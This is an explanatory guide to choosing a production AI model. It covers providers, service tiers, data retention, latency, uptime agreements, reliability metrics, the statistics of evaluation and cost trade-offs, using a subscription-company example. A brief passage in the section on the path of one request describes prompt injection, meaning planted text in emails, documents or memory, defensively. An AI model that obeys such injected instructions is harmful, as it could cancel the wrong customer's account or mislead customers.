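# Choosing a frontier AI model for production: quality, security, privacy, speed, reliability and regional availability

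## What an organisation chooses when it ships a model

Most organisations use large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, as a service. A provider, either the model's developer or a cloud company, runs the model and sells access to a deployer, which builds it into its own product or work. Comparisons of models usually rest on test scores. A deployer needs a model that scores well, but it also needs fast answers, a reliable service, consistent behaviour from day to day, resistance to attack, and data handling that its lawyers and customers can accept. Several of these properties depend on who runs the model, at what speed setting, and under which contract, rather than on the model itself.

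Suppose a company that sells subscriptions in Europe wants a customer-service assistant that can answer questions about bills and cancel a plan on request.

### Four layers of the choice

The company first picks a model. A hosted model runs on a provider's machines, and the company uses it over the network. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers set by training, and run the model on machines they choose. The company may also have to pick a version. Providers offer model snapshots, which are dated versions that the company can request by name, such as OpenAI's "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23".

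The second layer is the provider, because several companies may sell the same model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Anthropic's Claude models through two products. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the machines. In the other, described in *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the service and AWS handles login and billing. The products differ in who processes the customer's text, who sets the usage limits and how soon new features arrive. They also draw on separate pools of capacity, so a deployer can keep one as a fallback in case the other fails. For a hospital or a government office, compliance may decide the choice, since AWS warns that the Anthropic-run product falls outside the standard AWS compliance certifications and audit reports. AWS lists both companies as data processors for that product. Anthropic specifies that it processes the prompts and answers, while AWS processes billing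 and identity data.

The next choice is the service tier, which offers the same model at a different speed, priority or price. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* describes four for Bedrock: Reserved (capacity set aside in advance), Priority (requests that go ahead of others), Standard, and Flex (cheaper and slower, for work that can wait). OpenAI sells a faster tier that, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, runs up to 2.5 times as fast as its standard one. If a deployer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may serve some requests at the standard speed and price. It records the change in a response field, which the deployer's software has to check.

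The last layer is the contract and its data settings. OpenAI does not train on data that customers send through its API unless they opt in, but by default it stores monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Some customers can get zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines as not keeping prompts or responses after processing a request. There are exceptions, such as images that OpenAI's scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it still keeps. Two of the location settings are easy to confuse. Regional storage is a commitment to keep any customer content saved to disk in a named region, while regional processing is a commitment to run the model there. Seven of the ten regions that OpenAI offered in November 2026 came with storage only.

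Not every combination of these layers is available. In November 2026 a deployer could not use Fast mode with European data residency (OpenAI's name for its regional settings) on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Sol, although it could on GPT-6.1 Sol. When asked in its *Fast mode FAQ* whether the two are compatible, OpenAI simply answers "Yes", but it lists the exceptions in its developer documentation. A deployer therefore has to check and test the exact combination it means to buy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, and that changing a prompt, model or tool may invalidate earlier evidence.

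### The path of one request

When a customer types "cancel my subscription" into a company's app, the app sends the message to the company's servers, its back end. Software there builds the full prompt by adding standing instructions, the conversation so far, the customer's account record and perhaps a page of the cancellation policy that a search tool fetched.

Much can go wrong before any AI provider is involved. A slow database adds delay. The search tool may fetch last year's policy, which the model then presents as current. Pan and colleagues describe the same failure in a maintenance assistant that uses an outdated procedure, even though no single component has broken. The back end's logs now hold a copy of the customer's personal data. The fetched material can also contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in something the model reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions.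 An attacker might put such text in a support email or a shared document, or get it into the notes an assistant keeps between conversations.

The back end also holds the API key, the secret credential that identifies the company to the provider. Anyone who steals it can send requests in the company's name, so OpenAI's *Production best practices* advises developers to keep keys out of their code and public repositories. A company's contract with the provider can also rule out calling the model directly from the customer's browser. *Claude API errors* explains that Anthropic blocks such calls for organisations with certain data arrangements, including zero data retention.

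The prompt then crosses the internet in encrypted form. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies encryption in transit and on disk, but neither protects the text while a machine is processing it. Either the provider or another company must first decrypt the request. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to do this for its American and European addresses. A gateway checks the key, applies usage limits and may write an audit log. A router may then pick the model, region or group of machines. Deployers can also do their own routing, choosing a model for each request by its difficulty, sensitivity or cost.

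The rest happens on the provider's servers. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are often parts of words. Models take in and generate text as tokens, and providers bill by the token. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words. The request waits in a queue while the server gathers others to run alongside it. The chips then process the whole prompt and generate the answer one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it.

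Two measures describe the resulting delay. Time to first token is the time between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Output speed is the number of tokens per second after that. Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt* (2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of time to first token: 120 milliseconds in the queue, 10 for splitting the text into tokens, 180 for reading the prompt and 40 on the network, about 350 in all. Cisco, which sells network equipment, argues that the network's share will grow as chips get faster, but in its example queueing takes three times as long as the network. It estimates that queueing alone takes from 50 to more than 300 milliseconds under heavy load.

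For the whole answer, Cisco uses the approximation

total time ≈ time to first token + (N − 1) × time per token,

where N is the number of tokens in the answer, and Microsoft gives customers nearly the same formula. A reply of 300 tokens, some 225 words, that starts after 350 milliseconds would finish in about 3.3 seconds at 100 tokens per second, and in about 7.8 seconds at 40. Streaming, which shows the text as it arrives, lets the customer start reading earlier but does not make the last word come any sooner.

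The provider can also fail to answer. Anthropic uses different error codes for a deployer reaching its usage limit (429), an internal fault (500), a timeout (504) and an overloaded service (529). The limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* are maximums and don't guarantee a minimum level of service, so a deployer that stays below them can still get an overload error. A streamed answer can also break off after the server has reported success, and software that checks only the initial status code will miss the failure.

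To cancel the plan, the model has to request a tool call, here to a function in the company's billing system. The back end runs the function and sends the result to the model in another request, which brings the same delays and chances of failure as the first. If the tool belongs to a third party, that party's retention policy applies to any data it receives, even if the model's provider keeps nothing. Tools also make prompt injection more dangerous, because an assistant with access to billing can cancel the wrong account as well as mislead a customer.

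### Two senses of "reliable"

Engineers who run web services usually use "reliability" to mean availability, the share of time in which the service answers requests successfully. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on running large services, notes that teams often measure it as the fraction of well-formed requests that succeed. A request succeeds in this sense if a response comes back, so an assistant that answers every customer but gives the wrong notice period has perfect availability. TechTarget's *The operational reality of enterprise AI* makes the same point about monitoring, noting that a server can be healthy while the model on it gives inaccurate answers.

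The other sense is consistency, meaning how far a model's answers stay equally good across repeated runs, rewordings and versions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency across repeated runs in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

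The formula separates assistants that an ordinary test would rank as equal. Suppose two assistants each resolve 90% of enquiries. One fails on the same tenth of enquiries every time and scores 1, and the company can find out which those are and send them to its staff. The other fails one time in ten on every enquiry and scores 0.64, so the company can't tell which enquiries to send to staff. Rabanser and colleagues treat rewording as a separate property, robustness. In their example, "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same result. They also stress that reliability does not follow from capability. A weaker model can be more dependable on the tasks it handles.

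### Percentiles, targets and guarantees

Delay varies from one request to the next, and an average hides the variation. Google describes a service in which a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take twenty times as long. If the other 95% all took exactly 50 milliseconds, the average would be 97.5 milliseconds, a wait that no user had. Percentiles show the variation. Half of all requests finish within the median, or 50th percentile, which describes the ordinary case, and 99 in 100 finish within the 99th percentile, which describes a plausible bad case.

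One request in a hundred is slower than the 99th percentile, and an assistant may call the model five times to handle a single cancellation. If slow calls were independent, about 4.9% of customers would get at least one (1 − 0.99⁵). In practice, slow calls tend to cluster when the service is busy, so customers who write at those hours would get more of them.

A deployer can turn such a figure into an internal target, for example that 99% of replies begin within two seconds. Google calls this a service level objective and distinguishes it from a service level agreement, which is a contract with consequences for missing the target. Google also advises teams to set a tighter target internally than the one they advertise, so they can fix a problem before customers see it.

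Some uptime figures are weaker guarantees than they seem. Anthropic's *Service tiers* lists "best-effort availability" for the standard tier, and a 99.5% uptime target only for Priority Tier, which Anthropic no longer sells. AWS recommends its Reserved tier for applications that "cannot tolerate any downtime", but its target is also 99.5%, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

A provider that misses the uptime guaranteed in its contract usually owes the customer a credit against future bills. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) look similar but count failures differently.

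| | Google Cloud (Gemini) | AWS (Bedrock) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly uptime | 99.5%, or 95% for models designated for shorter availability | 99.9% |
| What lowers the figure | Periods of at least five minutes in which more than 5% of valid requests return a server error | Any request that returns a 500 error, averaged over five-minute intervals |
| Credit, by size of shortfall | 10%, 25% or 50% of the monthly bill for the service | 10%, 25% or 100% of the month's charges in the affected region |
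| How to claim | Within 30 days, with log files | By the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, with request logs |

Suppose 4% of requests return a 500 error, spread evenly over a month. Uptime is 100% under Google Cloud's definition but 96% under AWS's, which lets the customer claim a credit for a quarter of the charges. Neither company counts wrong answers, or requests refused because the customer exceeded its quota, against uptime. Both make the credit the customer's only remedy, so a customer that loses a day's business gets back no more than its AI bill.

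Speed guarantees are narrower still. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% uptime and "99% > 80 tokens per second", with credits for customers on Enterprise agreements. Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra carries no speed guarantee. Google Cloud guarantees output speed for three Gemini 2.5 models to customers who reserve capacity, but it uses the median speed in each five-minute interval, so nearly half the answers in every interval could be too slow without breaching the guarantee. Measurement also starts at the first visible token, which excludes the wait before any text appears, the delay that chat customers notice most.

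### Why the highest score may not win

Suppose the subscription company has tested two hosted models on past enquiries. Model A resolves 94% and model B 90%. The company has promised customers that their data will be processed in Europe, and it has found that people abandon the chat if nothing appears within two seconds. A's provider runs the model in Europe only on the standard tier, where the 99th percentile of time to first token is six seconds. The equivalent figure for B in Europe is 1.5 seconds. And although A cancels the plan when a customer writes "cancel my subscription", it sometimes only explains the policy when the customer writes "end my plan".

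European processing is a requirement, so any option that lacks it is excluded. If the two-second limit is also a requirement, A is excluded despite its extra four points. If the company instead treats speed as a preference, which it can trade against other qualities, A remains an option. A team that summarises old enquiries overnight would have no reason to care about six seconds and might well choose A. If A's provider opened its faster tier in Europe next month, A could also meet the speed limit without any change to the model, but the cancellation problem would remain.

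## How teams decide which model is good enough

The subscription company could compare its two models because it had tried both on its own past enquiries. Most teams that deploy AI have no such test. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines what teams do instead. It covers agents, which are systems in which a model works through a task in several steps and uses tools, as the company's assistant does when it cancels a plan.

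### What teams with working systems do

Between April and November 2025 the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. They found the first interviewees among their own professional contacts and later ones through referrals and talks at developer events. They advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit, a meetup and an online course, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X.

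The study describes its results as qualitative evidence, not fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas, company policy decided who could talk, and the survey leans towards the researchers' own networks. The main results also leave out projects that never reached a pilot. Because respondents could skip any question, most figures rest on far fewer than 86 answers.

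| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Used closed models, whose parameters the developer does not release | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| Had no formal benchmark | 15 of 20 (75%) | Interviews |
| Combined several models | 59% | 22 survey answers |
| Could accept a delay of minutes or longer | 66% | 53 survey answers |
| Retrieved confidential or sensitive data | 69% | 29 survey answers |
| Had people check the output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
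| Had a model grade the output | 52% | 31 survey answers |

The interviewed teams mostly chose a model by trying the most powerful ones they could get and keeping whichever did best on their task. They said the cost of running even an expensive model was negligible compared with the wages of the medical staff or senior engineers whose time it saved. The three teams that used open-weight models had unusually high usage or rules against sharing their data.

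Teams tolerated delay because 15 of the 20 systems could work in the background, and an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as handing the job to a colleague. This is of little use to the subscription company, whose customers wait in a live chat. Its position is closer to that of teams building voice agents, who named delay as their top challenge.

Pan and colleagues report that reliability is the main difficulty in development, but their evidence is thin. Only 29 people with deployed systems ranked the five categories of difficulty, and 11 of them (38%) put "core technical performance" first. Even if those 29 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. That category also covers scalability, response time and computing resources, not just reliability. Another 17% put compliance and user trust first, and 3% put transparency and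 governance first. Security is included in "system integration and validation" and has no category of its own, so we can't tell from the ranking how hard teams find it.

### Why public scores predict poorly for a particular job

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its score helps a deployer only if the benchmark measures the ability the job needs, a property researchers call construct validity. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) notes that nearly half of recent benchmarks add large amounts of model-written text to a small set of real examples. A candidate model can score well by learning patterns in that text and still do poorly on a confused letter from a citizen.

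*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether scores on common-sense benchmarks predict performance on tasks that require common sense. The researchers ran 23 open-weight models through four well-known benchmarks and eight of these tasks, including recognising that someone holds a false belief. They then checked whether the benchmark scores improved predictions for a family of models they had left out, beyond what model size and general test scores already provided. The scores helped consistently on three of the eight tasks but were of little use for sarcasm. For indirect requests, which an assistant must recognise when a customer writes "I don't really use this any more", the result depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks predicted no better. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and one task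 had only 31 questions, so some of the weak predictions may be noise.

A German study comes closer to a real purchasing decision. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned printing and identity company, tested 39 models on German administrative work. They ranked the models once on public data alone and once with their own data added. The two rankings broadly agreed, with correlations of 0.91 for summaries and 0.88 for question answering, where 1 would mean an identical order. The top tens differed more, sharing only seven models for summaries and six for question answering. Some of that difference could be chance, because one in-house set had just 40 cases but counted as much as public sets with more than 800.

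A model's rank can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Dalerci and colleagues gave 15 of the models three differently worded instructions for the same summaries, and some moved up to seven places in the overall ranking. The strong and weak groups still did not overlap. Developers may also have trained a model on the public questions. The Bundesdruckerei team used private data partly to guard against this, but did not check whether it had happened.

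Public scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist but are a poor basis for choosing a model from it. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel (2026) argues that agent rankings based on average scores don't carry over to new settings. Patel would judge configurations by predictive validity, meaning how well their ranking on known tasks matches their ranking on unseen ones.

### Building a test from the organisation's own cases

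Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their own benchmark. One wrote its benchmark from scratch with expert answers, and four built theirs from existing material, such as logs, support tickets and software tests. Teams in different industries arrived at much the same method. They start with a set of questions and "golden" answers, collect what users ask, and extend the set as experts review it.

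The subscription company could start by drawing several hundred past enquiries at random, so that common questions appear as often as they do in practice. Rare cases where mistakes are expensive, such as a customer with two accounts who wants to cancel one, need a separate set with its own score, since a random sample would contain hardly any. A billing expert then writes down what counts as a correct result. For a cancellation, the right plan must have ended on the right date, which software can check in the billing system. For an explanation of a bill, the expert lists the points that the answer must contain. A second expert should mark a sample independently, because experts can disagree. Dalerci and colleagues cite typical agreement scores of 0.4 to 0.7 among people who judge summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

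The consultancy BCG advises giving every candidate the same prompts and scoring the results against the same golden answers. The company also has to set some cases aside while it adjusts its prompts. Otherwise it tunes the system to the test, and the score will overstate how well the system performs. Because past enquiries contain personal data, a provider on trial needs the same data terms as a provider in production.

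Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many teams have a second model grade them. Dalerci and colleagues tested such judges by having three models from different companies mark the same 200 answers on each of five measures. The judges' agreement reached the conventional threshold on only one measure, factual correctness in question answering. They differed from each other two to four times as much as a single judge differed from itself on repeat marking, which suggests different standards and not just random variation. GPT-4o Mini, for example, rejected answers unless the source stated the causal link outright, including some that matched the reference answer exactly. All the teams in the Berkeley interviews that used a model as judge also had people check its work. Some sent experts the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest.

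A good test takes time to build. Two of the interviewed teams described spending months collecting and labelling data. In a buyer survey reported by Fortune (2026), a third of respondents said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. Teams without a test set relied on user feedback and on A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

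The company can set a standard for "good enough" by grading its own staff's past answers in the same way. Few teams seem to do this. Of the survey respondents with deployed agents, 39% had compared them with existing software or human work.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the company tries two more models. Model C gets 90% right on 500 cases, and model D gets 92% right on another 500. Each test is a sample of all the enquiries that might arrive, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to measure this uncertainty. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, of the difference between the two scores is

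√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −1.5 to +5.5 points. So D may be much better than C or slightly worse, and the test can't settle which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points, the company would need about 3,200 cases per model. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, likewise warns that a two-point gap is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand items.

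A company learns more from each case when it tests both models on the same ones. Some enquiries are hard for any model, and when both models fail on them, the failures cancel out, so only the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong affect the comparison. The benefit of using the same cases depends on how often the two models fail together. In each row below, C still scores 90% and D 92% on the same 500 cases.

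| Both wrong | Only C wrong | Only D wrong | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for D's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 36 | 1.8 | −1.5 to +5.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.1 | −0.1 to +4.1 |
| 35 | 15 | 5 | 0.9 | +0.3 to +3.7 |

If the two models share only four failures, the number chance would produce if their mistakes were unrelated, the company gains nothing. With 35 shared failures, the same two scores are enough to rank D ahead.

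Miller also gives a formula for planning such a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases is

n ≈ 7.85 × v / d²,

where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on each case. With 30 shared failures v is about 0.06, so the company needs roughly 1,170 cases to detect two points, against 3,200 per model without sharing. In Miller's own example, with v at 1/9 and a difference of three points, the answer is 969. Halving the difference quadruples the number of cases.

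*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that a leaderboard with one error bar per model can't in general show whether two models differ, because the precision of a comparison depends on which two are being compared. The formulas also assume that cases are independent, but ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten separate questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the real uncertainty about 1.7 to 2.5 times the stated one. Any team can copy an easy check from the paper's method by testing the same model twice, as if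 it were two candidates, since any difference between the results is noise.

Small private tests may not be able to rank current models. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tested 13 configurations of recent models on 16 private scientific tasks. Twelve did better than chance, but no pair differed detectably. In the German study, 16 of the 39 models tied for first place in question answering, meaning that their confidence intervals overlapped with the leader's. That criterion is cautious, and comparing the models case by case would probably break some of the ties.

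### What an extra point of accuracy is worth

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose putting accuracy, speed and price on one scale by expressing them all in money:

cost per request = model's price + (delay × price of delay) + (error rate × price of error).

The price of error is what the organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. The company's original candidates, A and B, succeed on 94% and 90% of enquiries. Suppose A costs 5 cents per enquiry, B costs 2 cents, and staff handle each failure at a cost of $6. Ignoring delay, the total cost per enquiry is $0.41 for A (0.05 + 0.06 × 6) and $0.62 for B (0.02 + 0.10 × 6). On 100,000 enquiries a month, A saves $21,000 overall, even though its AI bill is $3,000 higher.

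The two models break even when the cost of a mistake equals the extra price divided by the extra accuracy, here $0.03 / 0.04, or 75 cents. If a mistake costs less than that, B is the better buy. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82.5% accuracy at just under $0.25 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview reached 78% at $0.03. By the same calculation, the more expensive models are the better buy once a mistake costs more than about $4.90.

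This assumes that all mistakes cost the same, which is rarely true. Suppose A cancels the wrong account in one of every hundred enquiries, which costs $60 to put right, while its other failures and all of B's go to staff. A's cost rises to $0.95 per enquiry, and B becomes the cheaper model despite its lower score. Teams should therefore count expensive errors separately.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than computing. They tested this on hard mathematics problems with models from 2024 and 2025. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, paid off once a mistake cost more than 20 cents if waiting was free, and generally once it cost more than $10 if a minute of waiting cost up to $5. The engineers in the Berkeley interviews reasoned similarly.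 The argument is weaker for simple, high-volume work, where a mistake may cost only a few cents.

The price of error is also hard to estimate. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500, and get $333. This leaves out the harm to the patient, so a hospital that relied on it would undervalue accuracy. They suggest finding the best model for a range of prices of error, since the same model is often best across most of the range.

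The break-even calculation also determines how precise a test must be. If a failure costs $6 and the better model costs 3 cents more per case, a lead of half a percentage point pays for itself. Detecting a lead that small would take nearly 19,000 cases run on both models, even if the models fail together as often as in the middle row of the table above. Few companies have that many expert-checked answers. If two models are otherwise alike, the company can take the one with the higher score, which is the better bet even without proof. If the higher-scoring model is slower or can't run in Europe, a lead that might be due to chance is a poor reason to choose it.

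### What buyers say they weigh and what they choose

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed firms. It was published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that discloses it invests in OpenAI. A research vendor picked the participants from its own database, so they are not a random sample and may be ahead of most companies in using AI. Among the executives, 65% said they prefer established suppliers when those suppliers have a product, because of trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Just over a third said they prefer closed models, because of the pace of improvement, a shortage of in-house AI staff and, to the surprise of Wang and colleagues, data security.

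The companies' use of models doesn't quite match their stated preferences. OpenAI's models were in production at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%, so many that state no preference for closed suppliers use them anyway. The executives attributed Anthropic's growth to gains in capability, yet many OpenAI customers still ran older models that they had adopted early and that "work well enough". Despite the companies' attachment to established suppliers, 81% were testing or using at least three model families. These figures on use are also self-reported.

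Other buyers say they put security first. In Slator's *Crowdin Survey Enterprise AI Use*, 152 professionals at American and Canadian enterprises put security and governance ahead of finding one best model for translation. Nearly half (47.4%) used several providers. Crowdin sells translation management software that can connect to several models, so it benefits commercially from this result. In Daftari's *The push for AI sovereignty* (2026), Paul Henninger, a head of consulting at KPMG, says that security and sovereignty, meaning control over one's own AI systems and data, are becoming purchasing criteria.

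The engineers Pan and colleagues interviewed said they put output quality ahead of security, although most of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data. They handled privacy through contracts that stop providers from training on user data, and security by limiting what agents can do. Six teams, for example, let their agents read data but not change anything. The gap between executives and engineers may be smaller than it looks, because a company's lawyers may rule out most providers over privacy before testing begins. The engineers who compare the remaining models then won't list privacy among their difficulties, even though it has already shaped the choice.

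## How long a model takes to answer, and what faster service costs

The subscription company's customers wait in a live chat, so it needs to know what causes the delay before it pays to reduce it. A model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chips can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because all of the text already exists, and they store intermediate results that the model will need later. In the second, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of 300 tokens therefore normally takes about 300 passes through the model.

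Many providers shorten response times with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and a large model checks them in a single pass. Predictable text, such as a standard cancellation notice, therefore comes out faster than unusual text.

Long prompts delay the first word. Epoch AI, a research group, sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Sol took 1.3 seconds to start answering a 50,000-token prompt and 17.4 seconds for one of 850,000. For Claude Sonnet 5, every additional 10,000 tokens added about 0.13 seconds, regardless of prompt length. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they added 0.14 seconds near 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds near a million. The likely cause is attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. If every token attends to all the earlier ones, the work grows with the square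 of the prompt's length, but some models use designs that avoid most of this growth. A billing enquiry with a few thousand tokens of context is far too short for the delay to matter.

### Why sharing a server makes it cheaper and slower

For each pass, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. With a single user, this takes much longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chip's computing power sits idle. Providers therefore run many requests together in a batch, and each fetch serves all of them. Batching makes each pass slower, because the chip has more arithmetic to do and must also fetch the stored results of every conversation in the batch.

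Suppose a server costs $30 an hour and generates one token for each request it is handling on every pass. If it handles one request and each pass takes 10 milliseconds, the customer gets 100 tokens per second, at a cost of $83 per million tokens. If it handles a batch of 64 requests and each pass takes 20 milliseconds, each customer gets 50 tokens per second, but the server produces 3,200 and the cost falls to $2.60 per million. In this invented example, halving the speed cuts the cost by a factor of 32. Real servers differ, but the trade-off is strong enough that Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* bars providers from running the benchmarking company's requests in smaller batches than ordinary customers get.

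Busy servers also make new requests wait. In the simplest textbook queue, the average wait is the average time needed to serve one request multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the server is busy. At 50% the wait equals one service time, and at 90% it equals nine. AI servers handle many requests at once, so these figures don't apply to them, but delay still rises steeply as a service nears its capacity. Epoch AI suspects that queueing and routing caused much of the variation in its measurements.

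### Adding up the wait

Written with output speed, the approximation for a whole answer is

total time = time to first token + output tokens / output speed.

The first term is the time spent on the network, in the queue and on prefill. Suppose it is 1.5 seconds, and the company can choose between a service that generates 60 tokens per second and one that generates 150.

| Answer | At 60 tokens per second | At 150 tokens per second |
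|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 34.8 s | 14.8 s |
| 40 tokens | 2.2 s | 1.8 s |
| 40 tokens after 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens | 18.8 s | 8.4 s |

The faster service delivers the long answer 20 seconds sooner but the short one only 0.4 seconds sooner, because most of the short answer's delay comes before the model starts writing.

The last row surprises teams because reasoning models produce their intermediate steps as tokens, which the customer may never see. These tokens take as long to generate as visible ones, so they count as output in the formula, and the "first token" may be a hidden one. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the time to first answer token, which includes the reasoning. In the example, that time is about 18 seconds at the slower speed, during which the customer sees an empty chat window.

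Some published speeds already include the wait for the first token, so using them in the formula counts that wait twice. Since 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis has calculated output speed by dividing the number of tokens by the full duration of the request, including the first wait. By that measure, the slower service in the example would have a speed of 57 tokens per second on the long answer and 18 on the short one.

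Distance adds a little more delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a server 7,000 kilometres away adds at least 70 milliseconds for each round trip. Opening a new encrypted connection usually takes two more round trips. This hardly matters for one question, but an agent that makes ten calls in a row would wait at least 2.1 seconds on the network if it opened a new connection each time, and 0.8 seconds if it kept one open. OpenAI offers a mode that keeps the connection open, aimed at applications that call tools.

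An agent's total response time is the sum of the times for all its model calls and tool calls. Suppose a cancellation needs five model calls of 100 output tokens each, with four half-second tool calls in between. The cancellation takes 17.8 seconds at 60 tokens per second and 12.8 seconds at 150. If the company keeps the slower service but uses its own software to look up the account beforehand, it removes two model calls and two tool calls, and the total drops to 10.5 seconds. In this example, removing calls saves more time than buying faster service, and it also lowers the bill.

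### Less reasoning and smaller models

Most leading models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows how long answers take at each level. The score is an index combining tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Effort | Index score | Seconds to first answer token | Minutes per index task | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
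| Max | 57 | 200.4 | 19.2 | 45 |
| Extra high | 55 | 96.5 | 9.4 | 47 |
| High | 55 | 36.7 | 8.0 | 48 |
| Medium | 52 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 46 |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 49 |

The model writes at nearly the same speed at every setting, so almost all the difference in time comes from how much it writes. Going from max to high lowers the score by two points and cuts the time per task by more than half. Going from medium to low lowers the score by nine points and saves three and a half minutes. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so a team choosing today should expect different numbers and should run the same comparison on its own cases.

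More reasoning doesn't always help. The Decoder reports that the testing company Vals.ai ran Claude Opus 5 on programming tasks at all five reasoning levels. The score rose from 76.7% at low to 89.8% at high, then fell to about 88% at the two most expensive settings. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, the max setting scores 49, compared with 50 for the level below. Both drops are small enough to be noise, but in such cases a deployer that uses the top setting pays more and waits longer for no measurable gain.

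Output speed alone is a poor predictor of how long a job will take. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model, at max effort, produces 77 tokens per second, compared with 45 for GPT-6 Astra, and starts answering after 23 seconds instead of 200. But it takes 25.5 minutes per index task, compared with 19.2 for GPT-6 Astra, because it writes more than twice as many tokens. A more capable model can also save time by taking fewer steps. In OpenAI's simulations of computer tasks such as using menus and forms, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded on 72.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded on 65.7%.

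For simple work, a smaller model is usually the quickest. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra highest for quality, but neither is among the fastest per task. The fastest are small models run at low effort, led by GPT-6 Luna at 0.6 minutes per task and GPT-6.1 Terra at 1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. GPT-6 Luna also costs a hundredth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. Smaller models are less accurate, so whether one is suitable depends on how serious a mistake would be.

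The subscription company wanted text to appear within two seconds. At low effort, the average time to first answer token is 3.1 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 2.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.3 for Claude Fable 5.1, so all three would miss the limit. However, the averages include prompts of 100,000 tokens, and Artificial Analysis runs its tests from a single Google Cloud region in the United States. The company therefore has to measure response times from its own servers in Europe, with its own prompts.

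### Caching and streaming

Prompt caching stores the results of prefill, so the model doesn't have to process the same opening text again for every customer. It doesn't affect the answer's quality, but it works only if the prompts begin with the same text. Standing instructions and the cancellation policy should therefore come first, and the customer's name and question last.

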